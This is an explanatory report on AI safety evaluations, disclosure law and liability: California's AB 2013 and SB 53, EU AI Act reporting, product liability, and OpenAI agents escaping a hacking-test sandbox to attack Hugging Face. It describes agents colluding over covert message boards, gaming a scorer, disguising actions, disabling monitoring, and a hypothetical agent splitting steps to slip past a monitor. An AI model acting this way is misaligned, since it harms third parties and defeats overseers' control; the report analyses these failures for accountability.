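A lawsuit over a different California law could limit states' power to require any of these disclosures. AB 2013 requires generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, challenged the law in federal court on 29 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

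The company argues that the law takes its property by destroying the value of its trade secrets, is too vague to be constitutional, and forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes the First Amendment argument as the main threat to other laws. The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, because developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish under it.

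The outcome of the free-speech argument depends on how closely judges examine the state's reasons for the law. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, which few disclosure laws would likely survive. California wants rational-basis review, which gives the state much more freedom to require disclosure. The lower court chose an intermediate standard and refused to suspend the law while the case continued. SpaceXAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for one of the groups supporting the state, expected the judges to lean towards California. He warned that if companies keep asking courts to suspend AI laws, those laws could stop and restart unpredictably.

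California defends AB 2013 by arguing that consumers need accurate information when they choose a product. That argument applies to the parts of a transparency report that help customers, such as a model's intended uses and restrictions. It applies less well to a duty to publish a safety framework, since few people consider a developer's policy on biological weapons when choosing a chatbot. For the framework, the state would do better to argue that the public has an interest in preventing disasters and in holding companies to their promises.

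A broad ruling for SpaceXAI could therefore affect both uses of safety evaluations. Customers could lose the guarantee of a summary of risk assessments at release, and the Attorney General could lose the published framework against which to judge a developer. A court can strike down one part of SB 53 and leave the rest in force, so the confidential incident reports might survive. The ban on misleading statements might also survive, because it does not compel anyone to speak. If only the ban remained, a developer could be penalised for a misleading account of its tests but could avoid that risk by publishing nothing.

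## European Union rules: model reports, incident reports and product liability

SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments. European Union rules require them to give a regulator a much fuller account, and to file a separate report if the model later contributes to serious harm. Under a new liability law, both documents can become evidence in court.

The reporting duties come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

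Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to show developers how to meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but can do so in another way. The Code's part on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes the two reports in detail.

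### The Model Report

A developer that follows the Code writes a Model Report before putting a model on the EU market. It must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to the report by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, but the developer must immediately send its reasons for going ahead with the release.

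The developer's reasons must include a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. None of the three companies Reed and colleagues studied explained in its system card what results would have changed its conclusion. The developer must also describe how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it, which would help a court assign responsibility when many people were involved (the problem of many hands).

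The evaluation section covers much of the STREAM checklist. The developer reports every result relevant to systemic risk, along with the scoring method, the elicitation and any human baseline. It also compares the model's risks when safeguards are in place to the risks of the fully elicited model. For each relevant evaluation, it supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Random selection keeps the developer from picking only reassuring examples, although five samples may easily miss a rare failure.

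The Code also sets standards for testing. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the attackers they are worried about would. They should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week, which would be far short of 20 business days.

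Developers must normally bring in independent evaluators as well. Under a related provision on monitoring after release, a developer must give outside evaluators free access to its most capable models and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This partly settles the question of publication rights, which Anthropic and OpenAI left open when they promised to give evaluators access.

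A developer can skip outside evaluation and need not publish a summary if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would. This saves repeating tests on a slightly changed model. But a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, provided there is no other reason to think it unsafe. A mistake about the first model could then carry over to the second, as with Anthropic's CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5.

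Developers must update the report when something seriously undermines their argument for release, such as an incident, a new use of the model or a better test. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the update before releasing the change. They must also update reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. Each update includes a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. A similar record for GPT-4o could help the court in the Raine case.

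The AI Office sees the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer can remove commercially sensitive details from the summary, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards. The Act entitles companies that build products on the model to information about its abilities and limits, but they have no right to the Model Report. The report is therefore much more useful to a regulator deciding whether to restrict a model than to a hospital deciding whether to buy it.

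### Serious-incident reports

The second document, the incident report, is due after harm has occurred. The deadline depends on the type of harm and runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
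| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The rules allow more time to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because a computer breach or power grid failure can spread within hours. An early warning can then still protect others.

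The first report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the developer's response and any action the developer recommends the authorities take. It does not have to include the cause. While the incident remains unresolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks, and it must file a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. That report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed, and describe related patterns such as near misses.

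These are most of the records the court needed in the example of the dangerous drug combination. According to the Code, developers must start collecting them in advance because the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. Developers must keep incident records for at least five years and detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, which is far more than SB 53 requires.

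The EU rules also cover a wider range of incidents than SB 53, the California law. SB 53 does not cover a death like Adam Raine's, but in Europe a developer would probably have to report one if it thought its chatbot was reasonably likely to have contributed.

Under the Code, filing a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission repeated this when it published a reporting template in November 2025, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should reassure a company that has to report before it knows what happened. But unlike some aviation rules, the wording does not prevent a judge from reading the report. A claimant could still use a developer's statement that "our filter failed to stop the request", even though it does not admit legal fault.

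### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The AI Office reads both documents, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to act on them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

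An incident report can therefore lead to a new deployment decision, and a Model Report can become evidence in a case about the developer's conduct. Suppose a developer predicted in its Model Report that a filter would stop 99% of attacks, and an incident then reveals that it stopped about half. The Commission may want the model off the market until the filter works, and may also want to know whether the developer had good grounds for its prediction.

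The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

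In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. Arab 48 says the replies were about safety and security, which is hard to reconcile with Mondaq's account, so it is unclear how many developers had to explain their evaluations. The requests do not mean that anyone broke the law, and the Commission does not appear to have announced any breach by early December. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model.

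On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

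The AI Office will need enough skilled staff to read what it receives. If nobody has time to check a Model Report, it can do little to prevent an accident, though it may still be valuable evidence afterwards. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to five to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it. They also endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

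People outside the Commission have limited ways to start an inquiry. Employees can report a developer anonymously. Companies that build on a model can complain if they think its developer has neglected evaluations or incident reports. The general complaints tool excludes these duties, so an injured member of the public cannot use it to challenge a Model Report. Victims have to go to court for compensation because the fines do not provide it.

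### The revised Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. It lists software as a product, a point still undecided in the San Francisco cases against OpenAI. Liability is strict, so a claimant only has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", so summaries often give that date, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* does. The old directive covers products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. Models already on sale, such as Claude Opus 5.5, remain under the old rules, although lawyers may argue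 over whether a major update creates a new product.

Only individuals can claim compensation. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used solely for work, and damage to data that is not used for work at all. If an AI agent damaged a company's systems, the company would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

**Disclosure.** A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, so it will usually be narrower than American discovery. The court can also protect trade secrets. A defendant can obtain evidence from the claimant in a similar way. In a case like Raine, for example, OpenAI might ask for medical records or messages to friends.

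If a developer fails to disclose what the court orders, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The directive refers to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it is somewhat unclear whether the presumption applies to a company that deleted its logs years earlier. The Code's retention periods reduce that problem, because the minimum period for keeping descriptions of evaluations is ten years and most claims expire ten years after the product went on the market.

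The court also presumes a defect if the claimant proves that the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Breaking the Code alone would not be enough, since the Code is voluntary. Breaking the AI Act might be enough, but a developer could argue that the Act's rules on systemic risk are meant to prevent large-scale harm rather than one person's injury. That argument seems plausible for harm from a single bad chatbot answer but weak for an injury in a large cyberattack.

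The directive also requires courts to presume a causal link if a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown is likely. These presumptions could matter a great deal in AI cases, where few claimants can afford to test a model. They shift the burden of proof but don't establish the actual cause, and the developer can respond with its own evidence.

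A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the relevant time. As in a strict failure-to-warn claim in California, a developer can't rely on having skipped a well-known test, and one whose own evaluation had found the flaw would struggle to argue that it was undiscoverable. The relevant time includes any period in which the manufacturer still controls the product, which for an AI model on the developer's servers may last until the model is retired. Member states can keep existing laws that remove this defence, or pass new ones for specific kinds of product if they can justify them.

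Developers cannot use their terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person, though a court can reduce compensation if that person was partly at fault. A safer later model does not by itself make the earlier one defective, so the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 would not be enough to prove a defect in Europe. However, a court must consider any recall or restriction by the authorities, so an AI Office decision to recall or restrict a model can help the claim of someone the model had already injured.

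Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges should interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. Early claims could therefore have different outcomes in different member states.

### An invented case, from evaluation to damages

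Suppose a developer releases an AI agent, a model that can operate software by itself, in the EU on 1 February 2027. Before release, the developer ran 400 simulated office tasks to test whether the agent would bypass a required human approval step. The agent did so in eight tasks (2%). With a monitoring program running, one unauthorised action got through (0.25%). The Model Report includes both figures, five randomly selected transcripts and the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable with the monitor running.

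The AI Office can read all of this and ask for more transcripts. The public summary states only that the developer tested for unauthorised actions and found the risk acceptable. A German software company that builds a prescription service on the agent receives instructions to leave the monitor on but not the figures, so it cannot estimate how many unapproved prescriptions to expect. At a rate of 0.25%, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year might expect 250, if real renewals resembled the test.

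On 10 June the agent renews a patient's blood thinner without the doctor's approval, and the patient suffers serious internal bleeding. The software company finds the renewal in its logs and tells the developer on 21 June. The developer's first incident report is due by 6 July. The developer later discovers that the monitor was on but missed the action because the agent had split the renewal into two smaller steps.

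The developer sends this analysis to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The Code gives neither the patient nor the software company a right to see it. The AI Office can compare it with the Model Report and ask the developer to restrict the agent until the monitor works. Because the incident undermines the argument for release, the developer must also update the Model Report. Other customers may hear only that an update is available.

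In March 2028 the patient sues the developer and the software company in Germany. Her hospital records and the log of the renewal should be enough to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose the approval tests, the incident report and internal messages about the monitor. It would have no reason to order disclosure of the biological weapons tests. Her lawyers would first see the 2% and 0.25% figures more than a year after the AI Office did, and the judge could forbid them from sharing the figures.

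If the developer refuses to hand over the tests, the court presumes that the agent was defective. If the developer hands them over, the patient can argue that people are entitled to expect an agent not to bypass a doctor. The test figures alone would not prove her case, but the log records what the agent did on 10 June. Internal bleeding is a typical result of taking a blood thinner that should have been stopped, so the court would probably also presume that the defect caused the patient's bleeding. The developer could rebut that presumption by proving that her doctor would have approved the renewal anyway.

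The developer cannot credibly argue that the defect was undiscoverable, because its own test had found it. It would have a better defence if the software company had switched the monitor off, since the fault might then lie in the design of the prescription service, but the incident report records that the monitor was on. That finding would help the AI Office decide whether other customers can safely use the agent, but the engineers who wrote it would have known that the patient's lawyers might read it too.

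## The Hugging Face attack: published investigations and California's lawsuit

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 26 August OpenAI published its own investigation, and a team of outside researchers published another. California sued OpenAI in November, relying partly on what the company had published and partly on what it had told state officials.

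### How a safety test led to an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI turned off the filters its products use to block hacking. It relied on a sandbox, a closed computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

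The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for each other through a shared service for installing software, and agents later used that service to reach the internet. There they found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed. Using these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own software, they ran commands on its production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, they also downloaded four private code repositories.

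Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company said the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets apparently linked to hacking benchmarks. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

### OpenAI's technical report

In a report that runs to 37 pages, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI set out to explain how the attack happened, why its safeguards failed and what it would change. The most damaging part is its account of earlier problems, which were the main point of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

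| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for each other during training and got onto the internet | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the software service during an ExploitGym run | Responders traced an alert to the run and its message board, but on-call staff advised that it could continue |
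| 4–6 July | Used the service so heavily that it crashed | Found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and blocked the known routes |
| 7–13 July | Set up a new message board, found another way out and attacked Hugging Face | Resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19–21 July | Broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Followed up an alert, stopped the tests, contacted Hugging Face and announced the incident |

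OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says that when staff repaired the service in early July, incident-response leaders did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. Yet responders had found a message board a week earlier. An engineer at another laboratory can learn from this without knowing who was involved, for example by stopping any test in which isolated agents start communicating. A court would need to know who received the June finding and why it went no further, but OpenAI identifies nobody, which again raises Bovens's problem of many hands.

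On 25 July, OpenAI also responded to the investigation by stopping all training and use of the unreleased research model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had never planned to sell the model.

OpenAI retained the security company CrowdStrike, among other experts, to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way partly to claim legal privilege over the findings. California may therefore struggle to obtain CrowdStrike's work, even though OpenAI has published conclusions that draw on it.

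### The METR and Redwood investigation

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research wrote the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed. OpenAI added the last question.

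The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the text in which the models reasoned before acting. They accepted no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

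The return visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI's first set contained about 285 transcripts that it had selected for signs of the break-in. These could show how attackers operated, but they were a poor basis for estimating how many agents had not taken part. The later set covered nearly all the agents that had used the main board. Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

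OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so a randomly chosen one was unlikely to have attacked Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The 90% figure is more worrying for anyone planning to run many agents together. It doesn't prove that contact with other agents caused the behaviour, because agents with impossible tasks had more reason both to look for help and to cheat.

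Wijk and colleagues also give a different account of the motive. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for benchmark materials and solutions, and KQED reports a similar explanation from OpenAI. The METR and Redwood researchers found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce valid flags without solving the tasks. They held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face to get around this check, which OpenAI had never built. If this account is right, storing the answers more securely would not have prevented the attack.

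The counts are probably more reliable than the account of motives. Because there was so much material, the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. It also described a plainly deceptive act by an agent too charitably. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents had disguised. All the examples the researchers found were small experiments, and they might have missed a more skilful forgery.

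The researchers and OpenAI had agreed to leave several subjects out of the investigation:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the break-in had spread
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate

The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. According to The Decoder, the access METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation includes running the models involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour and examining the training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model, and the origin of its behaviour was outside the scope of their investigation.

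These limits affect both uses of the report. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so its customers would want to know whether it could behave this way in an ordinary product. OpenAI says its product guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought the hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing that was out of scope. A court would find much more detail in the report about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI's own timeline is more useful for establishing what the staff knew.

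OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report. The researchers kept the right to say whether it had removed anything important, but not to describe what was removed, and they stated that it had not. Their statement makes the redactions easier to accept, but it doesn't address the questions that the agreed scope left out.

### From the first letters to a lawsuit

State officials acted before the reports came out. Fifteen states demanded more information from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI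 agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) dates his subpoena to 30 September, while IBTimes UK places it in October.

California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls the case the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks, although Iowa had included a claim about agent testing in its broader suit a month earlier.

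California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition, which under state law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state is also suing for public nuisance, which concerns harm to a community or a large number of people. It cites the statutes for both claims on the title page, but not SB 53, whose reporting duty covers a narrow list of incidents.

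California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court could also count violations another way, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled. OpenAI probably has more to fear from the other remedies California wants, which are giving up profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order changing how the company develops and tests models. With such an order, the court would use evidence about past tests to control future ones, so the same judgment would hold OpenAI accountable and affect decisions about new models.

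In mid-November OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint in court, and no judge had ruled on it. The allegations are unproven.

### The evidence behind the allegations

California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before the attack, and OpenAI's own timeline strongly supports this claim. OpenAI can reply that it repaired the faults it found in early July and reported one to the software's maker, and that the agents then exploited a different, previously unknown fault. But the state does not have to prove that OpenAI could have predicted the exact fault, and after June, staff had good reason to expect that agents would look for another way to escape.

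The state also objects that OpenAI removes protections from models while testing them. This objection is less persuasive by itself, since a pre-mitigation test requires removing them. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI removed the filters without making sure the sandbox and monitoring could take their place. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

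Headwaters Wire reports that California accuses OpenAI of failing to provide the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI told the public in the framework that this monitoring was already in place, the state can compare that statement with the June and July records. If OpenAI described only a plan to add it later, the charge of deception becomes harder to prove.

According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites two more of OpenAI's publications. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These publications support the state's argument that the danger continues and that a court should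 therefore intervene, but they don't prove what OpenAI knew in July.

Some of the allegations do not depend on OpenAI being candid. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own records and found that the activity inside its systems lasted roughly two and a half days. California repeats both figures. It also alleges that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and 700 were in the attack, which matches the numbers given by Wijk and colleagues. The state also cites incidents involving the RubyGems code repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, and says OpenAI and third parties have identified similar attacks since July.

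California says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the suit, which would leave more than 50 undisclosed.

This figure counts cases in which OpenAI says it lost control, which need not mean 80 attacks on other companies. Bonta's office has also called them "cyber incidents", which sounds more serious. An agent that opened a forbidden web page might count as one case, and so might the whole Hugging Face attack, with its 700 participants. Without a definition and a description of each case, readers can learn little from the total about how dangerous the testing was. The dates of the cases matter more for liability than the total does. Twenty serious escapes before July would make the attack much easier to foresee, and twenty in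 October would suggest that the repairs had failed.

California alleges that on 20 September, after the repairs, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the state, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this is accurate, OpenAI's detection had become faster, but its response was still too slow.

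### The dispute over OpenAI's openness

The state says OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation. According to the state, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

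OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company listed its technical report, the outside report, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing incidents. It said California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

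Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI published an unusual amount about the Hugging Face attack, and it may have told the state very little about dozens of other incidents. The company went beyond its public statements when it gave the state the figure of 80, but a total without dates or descriptions is of little use to investigators. OpenAI said in its September framework that it would lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint. That makes the gap between 27 and 80 harder to defend, unless the company was still investigating the rest.

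The court can order OpenAI to produce the list of incidents, the internal messages about the June alert and the names of the people who let the run continue, and the judge may never have to decide whether the company was open in general. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some details from the public, such as flaws that other companies have not yet fixed, but those reasons are much weaker for withholding them from a court, which can seal the documents.

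### Incidents at other laboratories

NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have, but it gives no details of Meta's incidents and does not mention Google. Anthropic made its first announcement on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies had also set up improvised message boards.

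All this supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread, but it does not establish that "every major AI lab" has found it. A company that has announced no incidents may have had none, may not have looked for them, or may have chosen not to disclose them.

The companies have faced different legal consequences so far. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Two months later he sued only OpenAI, though Anthropic could still face a suit. TheWrap mentions no state investigation of Meta or Google.

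Publishing the most does not seem to be why OpenAI got into trouble, although its timeline certainly made California's complaint easier to write. The states' letter and Alabama's subpoena both came before the long reports of 26 August. Silence might not have protected OpenAI for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and had found an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. California's harshest criticism is about the incidents OpenAI did not describe.

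OpenAI also differs from the other companies in too many ways for a fair comparison. Hundreds of its agents attacked and reached a company's production systems, it had missed earlier warnings, and it had a dispute with the state over a subpoena. Any of these could explain why California sued it first. Isolating the effect of disclosure would require several incidents of similar severity in which some companies published detailed reports and others published little. Even then, the sample would omit companies that benefited from silence by successfully hiding an incident.

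Fear of the consequences can change what people write, even if nobody can yet measure the legal risk. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting in outside researchers after future incidents. They say this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

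## Aviation: investigating accidents without assigning blame

Accident investigators depend on witnesses who may have made the mistake they are describing. A pilot who expects a prosecutor to read her statement has good reason to say little. Civil aviation tries to avoid this problem by separating the investigation of why an aircraft crashed from the proceedings that decide who must pay damages or be punished.

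### Annex 13 and the American rule on accident reports

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international standards for air accident investigations in a document called Annex 13. Under Annex 13, the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Each country must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator, and must keep investigations separate from any proceedings about fault. Investigators still look for causes, but the annex defines "cause" so that naming one does not imply blame.

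Investigators and courts can still share evidence. If both want a flight recorder, for example, a court official can carry it to the laboratory where investigators read it, so it stays in the court's custody.

Some records get extra protection, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical information and investigators' opinions. A country can release them for purposes other than accident investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and later ones. ICAO requires this because people may otherwise stop speaking openly to investigators. But the annex directs anyone who wants a record to its original source, so an airline can't keep its maintenance logs from a court by giving them to investigators.

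In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. Under section 1154(b) of *Title 49* of the federal code, no part of an NTSB accident report "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages". According to the regulations in eCFR's *Definitions*, this ban applies to the "Board accident report", which contains the board's determinations, including the probable cause. A separate "factual accident report" contains the results of the investigator's work. The board does not object to the factual report's use in court, and no statute forbids it.

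In the earlier health chatbot example, a factual report would include the customer's conversation log and the developer's records of its March test. The board might name the product team's failure to test its new filter as the probable cause. The injured customer could show a jury the factual report, but her lawyers would have to argue the cause themselves, probably with their own expert.

Lawyers must be careful which documents they cite. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which Olympic Air sued a helicopter company in Washington state. The court struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, despite the argument that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible.

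The rule helps defendants as well as investigators. In *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), the plaintiffs wanted to use the NTSB's report to support their claims for injuries and punitive damages. The defendants, General Electric and United, asked the judge to exclude all of it. But the rule covers only suits for damages, so a state's suit for penalties and a court order, like California's against OpenAI, seems to fall outside its wording.

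### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Investigators would rather learn of a danger before anyone is hurt. Annex 13 notes that an accident and a "serious incident" differ only in the result, so investigators can learn as much from a near-collision as from a collision. But often nobody outside the cockpit knows about a near-collision unless the crew reports it.

*Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of Denmark's aviation regulator, traces the first American reporting system to a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began a voluntary reporting programme the following April. The FAA's earlier *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) had offered immunity for a year to people who reported near-collisions. An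 early form for the new programme promised that the agency would not discipline anyone involved in an incident reported within five days, except in cases of accidents, crimes, reckless operations, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

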